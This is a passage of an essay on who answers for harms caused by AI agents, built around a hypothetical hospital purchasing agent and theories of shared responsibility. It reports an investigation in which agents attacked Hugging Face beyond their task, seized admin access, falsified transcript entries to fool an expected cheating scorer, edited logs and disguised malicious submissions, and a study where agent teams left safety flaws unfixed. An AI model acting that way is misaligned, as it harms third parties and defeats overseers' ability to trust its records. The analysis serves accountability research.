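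At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit they checked how complete this set was by sampling messages and looking for the agent that had written each one. They could find the agent behind only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board.

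With the larger set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to an agent but not to a specific action. METR does not suggest that OpenAI had held anything back. But the investigators could easily have written a confident report based on the first set alone, and they found out how much was missing only because they had a second record to compare it with. The hospital could run the same check by looking in its own log for 100 messages from the supplier's files.

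The investigators used the records to work out when the agents started communicating, which agents coordinated the others and when the attack began. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and most of the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person, but none did.

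### Records that the agents had altered

About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, so the recorded action or result differed from the real one. The agents expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI was not running such a check. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. The investigators think large-scale falsification is unlikely, because they would have expected to find cases of intermediate scale as well, but they can't rule out having missed something subtler. Their first search for deceptive behaviour had missed all the falsified entries.

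This exposes a weakness in grading records by how well they resist later changes. A digital signature proves that nobody has altered an entry since the system wrote it. If the agent has interfered with what the system writes, the signature protects a false entry. It helps to have a record that the agent cannot reach. Some agents at OpenAI edited log files they had access to, but this did not affect the transcripts that the investigators used, because a separate mechanism produced them. For the hospital, the supplier's own record of the cancelled order would serve the same purpose.

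METR is more worried about its own analysis. Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious material to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

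OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report before publication. METR states that nothing important was removed without a note in the text. The investigators admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### The people missing from the account

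The investigation thoroughly traced messages to agents but did not trace decisions to people. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, and the agents' reasoning, attempts at concealment, collaboration and response to the benchmark's influence. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation.

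The report only briefly mentions the most important human decision, OpenAI's approval of a restart on 7 July. In late June, an agent had gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system, and agents were already using the system to leave one another messages. Heavy traffic from agents caused the system to fail on 4 July, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It paused some evaluations, dealt with the weakness that had given the agents administrator access, and switched to a fresh copy of the system. The runs that followed the restart led to the attack. METR doesn't say who approved the restart, whether that person knew that agents had been communicating through the system, or whether anyone objected.

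The report also doesn't name who decided to let agents that were supposed to be isolated share a system, or who decided to switch off the filters that normally block hacking. There may have been good reasons for both decisions. For example, a test of hacking ability is of little use if a filter blocks the hacking. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect that something outside the runs ended them, but don't know what. If a person did it, the report doesn't show whether that person knew about the attack.

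This incident could still score well on the measures in *Auditable Agents*. All the agents trace back to OpenAI, which launched them, so nearly every chain is complete if a company counts as the originator. A hospital could likewise reach 100% by entering its own name at the end of each chain. The measure therefore helps with the Catholic requirement only if the last link has to be a person or an office that one person holds.

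A complete chain can also contain very little information. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to other agents, many of whom passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled, nine had received assignments that traced back to this coordinator. No person had put it in charge. The chain behind it leads to the researchers who launched the benchmark and had given the agent a different task. They can explain why they launched the benchmark and what precautions they took, but they did not choose the work the agent handed out.

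OpenAI had reasons not to publish names, since a junior researcher who pressed the button on 7 July could easily become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for those who had made the decision. But an independent body could learn the names without publishing them and ask each person what they knew at the time. OpenAI published its own account on the same day as METR, whose investigators had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims. A court may eventually find out more, since California has sued OpenAI over the attack.

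### An agent's reasons and the real causes

The investigators had a running record of the reasoning each agent wrote down before it acted, which inquiries into human conduct almost never have. They used an AI model to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 agents showed an interest in the scorer, 89 showed an interest in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. In 25 cases, another agent had assigned the work. Most agents had several motives. The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail.

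Even if the labels are right, they describe only what the agents wrote. An agent's writing is good evidence of what it was aiming at, especially when its next actions fit, but weaker evidence of why it acted as it did, because the text may leave out some influences. One researcher pointed out that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. If that training was the main reason so many joined in, an agent that wrote about helping its peers described its aim accurately, but the cause was a decision somebody at OpenAI had made months earlier. This question was outside the scope of the investigation.

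An agent's later explanation is even weaker evidence. If the chief pharmacist asks the purchasing agent in week ten why it cancelled the order in week six, the agent can only construct a plausible answer from the surviving records. In the OpenAI incident, a reset had wiped part of one agent's record, and the agent later found messages it had no memory of sending. The hospital should treat such an answer as one more interpretation of the log, and a person still has to check it.

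A better way to find a cause is to run the same situation again with one thing changed. The hospital could give the agent exactly the information it had on the day of the cancellation, then repeat the test with a correct forecast. Each version needs many runs, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If the agent cancels the order in 60 of 100 runs with the original forecast and in 5 of 100 with the corrected one, the forecast made a large difference, whatever reason the agent wrote down. If the numbers are 60 and 58, the inquiry should test another factor, perhaps by removing the supplier's promise.

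Re-running systems doesn't always help much. Chen and colleagues gained only three percentage points from it, though they used it to check suspects in short tasks, not to compare hundreds of runs. It also requires access to the original model. METR's investigators could not question or re-run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it after the incident. That precaution was sensible, but it removed the best way of testing why the agents had behaved as they did. A hospital could lose the same opportunity if the developer replaces the model before anyone notices that a drug is missing. Its contract should therefore require the developer to keep the old version available for some months after each run, along with the exact inputs needed to repeat it.

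## Dividing responsibility among many people

An inquiry with good records might establish that the forecast was too low, that the alert was vaguely worded and that the purchasing officer closed it unread. The hospital would then know of more contributors than it could usefully hold responsible. An engineer at the developer chose the default alert threshold, and somebody in the hospital's IT department left it unchanged. The finance director wanted to spend less on expired stock, and the chief pharmacist approved a login that could cancel any order. None of them, acting alone, would have left the pharmacy without the drug.

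### Blaming the top, blaming everyone

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Thompson (1980) named this difficulty the problem of many hands. He rejected the two usual ways around it, holding whoever is at the top responsible and holding the whole organisation responsible, arguing that both distort what responsibility means. He instead proposed personal responsibility, which depends on whether someone's acts or omissions were a cause of the outcome and whether the person acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

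One problem with blaming the people at the top is that it is too easy. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that political leaders who "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences, and that doing so often ends the search for what went wrong too early. If the chief pharmacist took full responsibility on the second day of the shortage, the hospital might never learn that the developer's settings had buried the alert.

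Thompson has no objection to fining organisations, but he objects to holding only the organisation responsible. Doing so makes all its members equally guilty or excuses them all. An officer who had warned that the alerts were unmanageable would be treated the same as the manager who ignored the warning. Blaming only the organisation also doesn't spare individuals, because its members still bear the burden of any penalty and somebody has to carry out the reforms.

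People in large organisations can often truthfully say that if they hadn't done something, someone else would have. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that if this excuses one person, it equally excuses each possible replacement, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present.

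He also recommends describing the outcome more precisely. It may be impossible to find one person who caused "the shortage", but quite possible to find the person who let the agent's login cancel standing orders. He responds similarly to the plea of ignorance. To be responsible for a subordinate's mistake, an executive need not have foreseen that particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were probable. The chief pharmacist could have known that some harmful orders would get through, so "I didn't know about this one" is a weak defence.

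Thompson concedes that even after investigators have counted every individual fault, the harm can be greater than those faults seem to add up to. He proposes making named people responsible for the organisation's design from then on. Investigators would separate individual mistakes from structural defects, and the organisation would appoint overseers to monitor and correct its structure. If the overseers neglected this and harm occurred again, it would be clear that they were to blame.

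The official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 skipped the first step. It chose not to assign individual blame, and its report stated that information "was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it. Thompson objects that nobody could tell from this which jobs needed redesigning. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack similarly leaves out who approved the restart.

The overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, and Thompson admits that these conflict. The person who best understands the hospital pharmacy, for example, probably has friends working in it. A more basic limitation is that design responsibility mainly protects future patients, while a patient whose treatment the hospital has already postponed still needs somebody to answer for the old design.

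Helen Nissenbaum extended the argument to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Software usually has many hands behind it because teams write it in pieces, often on top of components from other companies. One of her main examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. She identified three further obstacles to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer (as when a hospital tells a patient that "the system made an error"), and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. She also wanted to keep the duty to answer for harm separate from the duty to compensate victims.

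### Could the group be responsible when no member is?

Thompson describes the problem of many hands as the difficulty of identifying who is responsible when many people contribute to an outcome. Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart (2015), in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, define it more narrowly as a situation where a collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome but none of its members can. On this definition, further investigation would not identify a responsible individual, because there isn't one.

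Their collectives include organised groups, people acting together, and people with no shared aim who could reasonably be expected to organise themselves to prevent a harm. The hospital, the developer and the forecasting firm might be a collective of this last kind, because between them they knew enough to prevent the shortage, but perhaps nobody had the job of combining what they knew.

It is easy to conclude too quickly that no individual is responsible for a harm that several people caused together. TU Delft's engineering ethics lecture *The Problem of Many Hands* gives the example of a new material for firefighters' clothing that becomes carcinogenic on contact with washing powder. The employee who cleans the outfits dies of cancer. The lecture concludes that several people's actions together led to the death, but that none of them can be held responsible. If nobody could have discovered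 the danger, though, it is hard to see why the group would be responsible either. If a routine test would have revealed it, whoever should have ordered the test is an obvious candidate. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) similarly attributes claims that responsibility goes missing in joint action mainly to faulty method.

*What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that when people with no organisation at all fail to act together, each is responsible for failing to contribute, and there is no additional entity to blame. Somebody who tried to organise the others and got no response is not at fault. In the hospital's case, if an engineer wrote to the pharmacy about standing orders and nobody replied, it would be false to say that they all failed to communicate.

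### How much did each silence matter?

Suppose the hospital had shown each proposed cancellation to a pharmacist, a ward doctor and the purchasing officer for review, and all three had stayed silent about this one. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* offers a way to measure how much each reviewer's silence mattered.

In "Responsibility and Blame" (Chockler and Halpern, 2004), an act can be a cause even if the outcome would have happened without it, as long as the outcome would have depended on it if some other things had been different. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the fewest other changes needed before the outcome depends on that person. Anyone whose act was not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the winner's six voters has degree 1, because any of them could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0,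 five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could change the result, so each voter has degree 1/6.

For the reviewers, the answer depends on how many objections the hospital required:

- If any one objection would have stopped the cancellation, nothing else had to change for the doctor's silence to matter. So k = 0, and each reviewer's degree is 1.
- If two were needed, one colleague would have had to object before the doctor's objection could decide the matter. So k = 1, and each reviewer's degree is 1/2.
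- If all three were needed, both colleagues would have had to object. So k = 2, and each reviewer's degree is 1/3.

These numbers add up to 3 under the one-objection rule, 1.5 under the two-objection rule and 1 only when the hospital needed all three objections, so they are not shares of a fixed total. A degree of 1 means that a reviewer could have prevented the cancellation without help, which can be true of several people at once. If a fourth reviewer with the same power had also stayed silent, the other three would still have a degree of 1. In cases of many hands generally, adding more people who could have stopped a harm doesn't reduce what each of them could have done.

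The numbers also don't measure blame, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which they think moral judgement requires. A reviewer who wanted the hospital to run out of the drug could get the same score as one who had been off sick.

They define a separate "degree of blame", the degree of responsibility a person should expect to bear given their beliefs before acting. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each thought any of the ten was equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

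This version can reproduce a familiar failure of committees, in which all three reviewers stay silent because each expects a colleague to object. Suppose one objection would prevent a shortage that is otherwise certain, and the doctor thinks each colleague has an independent 50% chance of objecting. The doctor's silence makes a difference only if both colleagues stay silent, which has a probability of 25%, so the degree of blame is 0.25. If the doctor thinks each colleague has a 90% chance of objecting, it falls to 0.01.

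Chockler and Halpern allow a court to use the beliefs a person should have had instead of the ones they actually had. Their example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing about a well-documented side effect. If the hospital's records showed that reviewers almost never objected, none of the three had good reason to rely on the others, and the figure returns to nearly 1. Most of the dispute is about what the reviewers ought to have known, and the arithmetic is simple once that is settled.

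Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe a hundred fishermen who share a lake where all the fish will die if ten of them overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so each one's blame is close to zero, although the group is clearly to blame. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group and ask how much it could have reduced the risk by coordinating, and how burdensome that would have been. They then divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each member adds to the group's power to prevent the harm, across every order in which the members could join.

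The Shapley value does produce shares. The table assumes that objecting cost nothing and that the group could certainly have stopped the cancellation.

| What would have stopped the cancellation | Degrees of responsibility | Their sum | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one objection | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Any two objections | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1.5 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| All three objections | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
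| The pharmacist's objection, or both of the others | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

In the first three rows, the shares are the same whether each reviewer could have prevented the cancellation alone or needed the other two. Equal shares therefore don't show whether a particular reviewer could have stopped the cancellation alone, which is what matters most to the patient.

People's reactions don't match either column. *Being implicated* describes three passers-by who each hear a man trapped under a beam and walk on, unaware of one another. Two of them together could have saved him, but one alone could not. It seems right to be indignant at all three over his death, even though no single passer-by's indifference explains it. The silent reviewers under the two-objection rule are in much the same position.

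### Social sin and cooperation in wrongdoing

In *Reconciliatio et Paenitentia*, his 1984 document on reconciliation and penance, John Paul II rejects purely collective blame (no. 16). He accepts the term "social sin", but not as a way to shift blame from individuals to a system or an anonymous collectivity. He holds that an institution is not itself the subject of moral acts, and that social sins are the accumulated result of many personal sins. These include the sins of people who could prevent or limit an evil but fail to do so out of laziness, fear, indifference or a "conspiracy of silence".

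Three years later, in no. 36 of the encyclical *Sollicitudo Rei Socialis*, John Paul II wrote of "structures of sin", which people create and entrench and which then lead others to sin. If the hospital pays managers a bonus for cutting waste but gives nobody credit for reporting a near miss, a manager who arrives later did not create this arrangement but may be at fault for keeping it. John Paul II and Thompson both accept that a bad structure can do harm no single person intended, and both still look for the people who built it or left it in place.

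This account works best when the harm is an accumulation of faults. But the shortage might have come from a series of reasonable decisions, including an honest estimate of demand and a sensible alert threshold that suited other drugs better. In that case, adding up personal sins could not explain the harm, and the Catholic position would have to be that somebody must still answer to the patients even though nobody sinned. That is consistent with the distinction Leo XIV draws between accountability and blame.

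Where someone has actually done wrong, Catholic moral theology has more precise criteria for who shares responsibility. According to no. 1868 of the Catechism, people share responsibility for another's sin if they take part in it directly and voluntarily, or if they order, advise, praise or approve it. They also share it if they protect those who commit the sin, or if they fail to disclose or hinder it when they have a duty to do so.

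Theologians also distinguish formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention, from material cooperation, in which the helper contributes without sharing it. Formal cooperation is always wrong, but material cooperation may be permissible if the helper's act is not itself wrong and there is a serious enough reason for it. The closer the help is to the wrong, the stronger the reason must be. In a 2005 statement on vaccines, the Pontifical Academy for Life used these distinctions and added passive cooperation, which means failing to denounce or prevent a wrong one had a duty to oppose.

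Suppose the finance director knew that the agent might leave patients without treatment but pushed for it to run unchecked to meet a savings target. A deputy who wanted the same thing and helped arrange it cooperated formally. An IT technician who set up the login as instructed, without knowing the risk, contributed materially and is probably blameless. A technician who knew the risk would need a good reason to go ahead, and fear of a reprimand would hardly be enough when patients' treatment was at stake.

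The three reviewers had a duty to object, so their silence may have been passive cooperation. The formula gives them equal degrees of responsibility, but the tradition can distinguish between them. One reviewer may have approved of the finance director's plan, another may have feared for their job, and the third may never have received the message, so their guilt could range from serious to none. The tradition provides no numbers, so it is less useful than the formula for dividing costs, but it is more useful for deciding what to say to each reviewer.

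These rules on cooperation apply only when someone else has done wrong. On the Catholic view, an AI agent cannot sin, so it cannot be the main culprit, with the people around it as accomplices. An investigator has to find a human wrong first, such as the decision to run the agent unchecked, and then ask who cooperated in it. If there was no such wrong, the rules don't apply, and the question becomes how to judge a harm that nobody foresaw.

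### Are some groups agents in their own right?

The strongest challenge to John Paul II's claim comes from *Group Agency* (2011), in which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations are agents in their own right because they form judgements, have goals and act on them. Such a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes.

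Their argument depends on how a group's judgements can differ from those of its members. In a case adapted from an example of Pettit's, a hospital committee of three has to decide whether the agent may cancel standing orders. The members agree that this is justified only if the agent is reliable enough, staff would notice a bad cancellation in time, and the savings are worth the remaining risk.

| | Reliable enough? | Would staff notice in time? | Worth the risk? | Allow cancellations? |
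|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it follows from the other answers |

Every member thinks the agent should not have this power, but the committee grants it if members vote on the three conditions and the conclusion is drawn from the results. When the drug runs out, each member can truthfully say they judged the permission unjustified. List and Pettit would hold the committee, or the hospital, responsible for the decision, because otherwise some of the responsibility would fall on no one.

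A defender of John Paul II could reply that the members saw the result. If all three thought it was wrong, each could have asked for another vote, and their silence is the kind of personal failing he described. This seems right for a committee that sits around a table, but it works less well if the members vote by secret ballot, since none of them knows that the others also disagree. The defender then has to trace responsibility to whoever chose the voting procedure. That person may have retired long ago, and may have had good reasons for the choice, because a procedure that follows its own premises is easier to explain to outsiders.

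So there may be cases in which List and Pettit would blame the hospital and John Paul II would find nobody to blame. This makes less practical difference than it seems to, because the Vatican already wants legal entities to be accountable for their use of AI, so the hospital would owe the patients an explanation and a remedy on either view. List and Pettit also don't think that a group's responsibility cancels that of its members. They and John Paul II disagree about whether the hospital itself can be guilty, and a patient could reasonably leave that open while still expecting a named person to come and explain.

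The problem becomes more serious if the members of the group are AI agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests, citing List and Pettit, that AI agents could form group agents as people do in corporations, with goals distinct from those of any member. It also warns that the problem of many hands would make accountability in such systems difficult to track. If a company run entirely by AI agents met List and Pettit's three conditions, their theory would seem to make it responsible even if it contained no people.

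That result would do little for an injured patient, because penalties put no pressure on agents. It would not cover the people who set up the company, own it or profit from it, and the patient would need to find those people.

### What changes when the many hands are AI agents

*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap attributed to AI is either the problem of many hands or a problem about collective agency. If so, AI agents add nothing fundamentally new. But they make the problem of many hands worse in at least one respect. When people do the work, anyone who handles a bad order might refuse to pass it on. If five agents replace five clerks, the order still goes through five steps, but nobody with a conscience handles it at any of them. Agents also can't form a conspiracy of silence in John Paul II's sense, because none of them is guilty of keeping silent.

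Agents can nevertheless reproduce the behaviour. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. It tested five of Anthropic's Claude models. In the main experiment, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set goals of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

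The researchers chose goals that were impossible to meet together, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient across all 100.

Programs built by teams of agents caught fewer sepsis cases than programs built by a single agent. The gap was largest for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, at 59 percentage points, or about 17 of the 28 patients. It was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for two less capable models. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A hospital therefore could not predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's record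 on another kind of task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, a term psychologists introduced in the 1960s to explain why bystanders often fail to help. Each programmer agent had to write one part of the program. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real patient data, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing sepsis cases. When they did discover the problem, they were more likely to leave it unfixed. Some wrote that another agent should deal with it, or that it didn't need fixing. Once the researchers adjusted statistically for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the average gap fell from 24 points to 4. Another AI model labelled these behaviours from the transcripts, and the researchers observed the behaviours but didn't manipulate them experimentally, so the analysis supports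 this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, worked better, especially when the project manager also wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

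| Change from the ordinary team | Gain on the sepsis task, in points | Gain on the news task, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |

These are averages over the five models. The safety lead's gain on the news task and the group chat's gain on the sepsis task could be due to chance. The effect of a lead also varied greatly between models. On the sepsis task, it made a 79-point difference for Mythos Preview and none for Opus 4.1. Diffusion of responsibility also explained much less of the gap on the news task. In a third set of tests, in which agents wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethical conduct score of Opus 4.1's team above the single agent's.

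A program can score high on safety without having good judgement. If it treated every patient, it would catch all the sepsis cases, but treatment would cost $4,000 per person, including the 72 who didn't need it. The study compares teams against a single agent, and the researchers assume that the single agent strikes the better balance.

For the hospital, giving one agent the duty to check the whole job and the authority to fix it may do more good than giving nine agents a general instruction to be careful. But the safety lead in this study was an AI agent, so appointing one may make the software safer without giving a patient anybody to question. The responsibility lies with whoever set up the team, and Thompson's idea of design responsibility fits that person well. After this study, anyone who deploys a team of agents without assigning one to check the result has been warned of the risk,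 at least if the team runs on Claude models.

Solozobov raises a problem of evidence that makes this harder. He compares how much of the record needed to review a decision four kinds of automated system routinely produce. Systems that follow fixed rules supply five of six elements, while systems of agents fully supply none, partly because the decision is spread over several agents and no single entry contains it. He bases this comparison on his own analysis and did not test working systems. If he is right, k is difficult to calculate, because doing so requires knowing what would have happened if one person had acted differently. With several agents between that person and the outcome, the hospital could often learn this only by running the agents again many times.

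### Is a human final decision enough?

One response is to make sure that a person takes the last step. The 2026 bombing of a school in Minab, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, suggests that this may do little to settle who is responsible. The strike killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes a campaign in which Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

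The causes are in dispute. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

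If Amodei is right about the final decision, an officer approved the strike and could have refused, so that officer's degree of responsibility is 1. A rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because several officers may have worked at once and some may have studied their targets for days. If the officer had a minute and an old file that described the building as military, the approval was a cause of the deaths but may have involved little fault. Ending the inquiry with the officer would make them a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over.

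If the families learned the officer's name, they would know who approved the strike, but not why a school was on the list. If the press reports are accurate, the more important people are those who should have updated the file, those who received the warnings and whoever set the pace of the campaign. Leo XIV's chain of responsibility in war also includes the people who trained and authorised the technology. Amodei's answer suggests that, by June, the head of the company that had trained the model could not trace the chain that far.

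## Judging outcomes that no one foresaw

Dividing responsibility among several people assumes there is some to divide. Suppose the hospital's inquiry found that everyone had done their job properly, and that the agent had still cancelled the order because of a combination of circumstances nobody had imagined. Some philosophers hold that nobody would be responsible, and that AI will make such cases common.

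### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) gave this argument its standard form in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the condition, which most people accept, that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if that person had control. To have control, a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives based on those facts.

Matthias argues that the operating manual determines who has control of an ordinary machine. The manual specifies what the machine will do, so whoever switches it on accepts responsibility for those results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but the maker is to blame if the candle explodes.

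A machine that learns while it works upsets this arrangement, because no manual can list what it will do. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in a tall building and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings after leaving the factory. The error isn't a defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Human supervision doesn't help, because the machine may be too fast or have more information than its supervisor, and if an expert were free to check everything it did, nobody would need the machine. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be fairly responsible for what they do, and that society cannot realistically give them up.

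In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons but drew a stricter conclusion. He argued that a just war requires someone who can fairly bear responsibility for each death. The programmer can't if the weapon makes choices the programmer could not predict. The officer who sent the weapon can't either, because the officer's orders did not determine the target. Punishing the weapon would achieve nothing because it cannot suffer. Sparrow therefore concluded that armies should not use such weapons, which is close to Leo XIV's view that people's responsibilities include rejecting some applications of AI.

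Matthias mostly treats responsibility as one thing, but in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps. They think Matthias was describing only the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, people can no longer explain to one another why they acted as they did. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from an institution that used AI. An active responsibility gap arises before any harm occurs, when the people who design or use a system don't understand their duties or aren't motivated to carry them out.

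Unforeseeable behaviour mainly affects culpability. The hospital can name people, train them and keep records no matter how unpredictable its agent is, and those measures address the other three gaps.

Matthias's argument also fits current agents less well than it first appears to. His lift rewrote its own settings, but the language model inside the hospital's agent normally stays fixed until the developer replaces it. Only the notes and records the model works from change. The hospital can therefore test the same model before it does the job and run it again afterwards, although the hospital still cannot predict each action.

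But someone who can't predict a machine's individual actions can still have considerable control over the risk, as some of Matthias's own footnotes suggest. He grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He also accepts that people can predict errors statistically, but dismisses this because a figure such as "97% of lifts work almost perfectly" does not guarantee that a particular lift will. Yet we often hold people responsible for risks on the basis of figures like that. An airline that skips inspections can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which of its aircraft would fail.

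### Replies to the argument

Several philosophers have tried to close the gap, and their replies differ more than they seem to. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich disputes the premise about control. He argues that commanders do have control over whether an autonomous weapon causes unjustified harm, and that people can be responsible because they are in command. If he is right, the chief pharmacist can be responsible for a cancelled order without having chosen to cancel it.

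Peter Königs does not deny that responsibility gaps exist, but in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022) he argues that those who believe in them have not made clear when they occur, and that even real gaps may be less worrying than people assume. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that such gaps exist, without relying on the earlier choice to deploy the system. He sees holding others responsible as a flexible set of practices that people can adapt to new technology, in some respects even to the machines themselves.

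Kirby and Danks (2024), in *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*, go further in that direction. They use the medieval distinction between intellect and will to reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the Catholic scholars discussed earlier, who use it to deny that machines are moral agents. In their view, if a developer writes explicit rules for how a self-driving taxi should behave at crossings, the developer is responsible for the result. If the taxi meets an oddly painted crossing and picks an option nobody expected, they attribute the choice to something like a will and hold the taxi responsible. They disagree with each other about what should follow, including whether the company is liable.

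The Vatican's denial that machines are moral agents rules out shifting responsibility to a machine whenever it does something unexpected. A practical objection, which doesn't depend on theology, is that a company could then reduce its own share of responsibility by selling a less predictable product.

Other writers accept that there may be a gap and ask whether somebody could volunteer to fill it. Champagne and Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a commander could agree in advance to take the blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon did. But a promise to take the blame doesn't make an innocent person guilty. Maximilian Kiener avoids this problem in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022) by arguing that people can make themselves answerable for a harm, before or after it happens, by declaring that they are, much as giving consent changes what others may do. A chief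 pharmacist could declare this when authorising the agent. The hospital should require the declaration, though, because a patient needs an answer even if nobody wants to give one.

John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some decisions, such as which of two patients gets the last dose of a drug, leave a serious moral claim unmet whatever anyone does, and they weigh heavily on whoever makes them. Machines could relieve people of some of that burden if society accepted that nobody was to blame for the outcome. This has some appeal for anyone who has had to make such a decision. But somebody has to choose the rule the machine uses to allocate the dose, and the family of the patient who goes without may reasonably ask that person to defend it. Leo XIV would probably object to delegating the decision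 at all.

### Blame in the Catechism and Aquinas

The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* sets conditions for blame that resemble Matthias's. A bad effect is imputable to a person, meaning it is their fault, only if it was foreseeable and they could have avoided it (no. 1737). Ignorance, inadvertence, fear and habit can reduce or remove responsibility (no. 1735).

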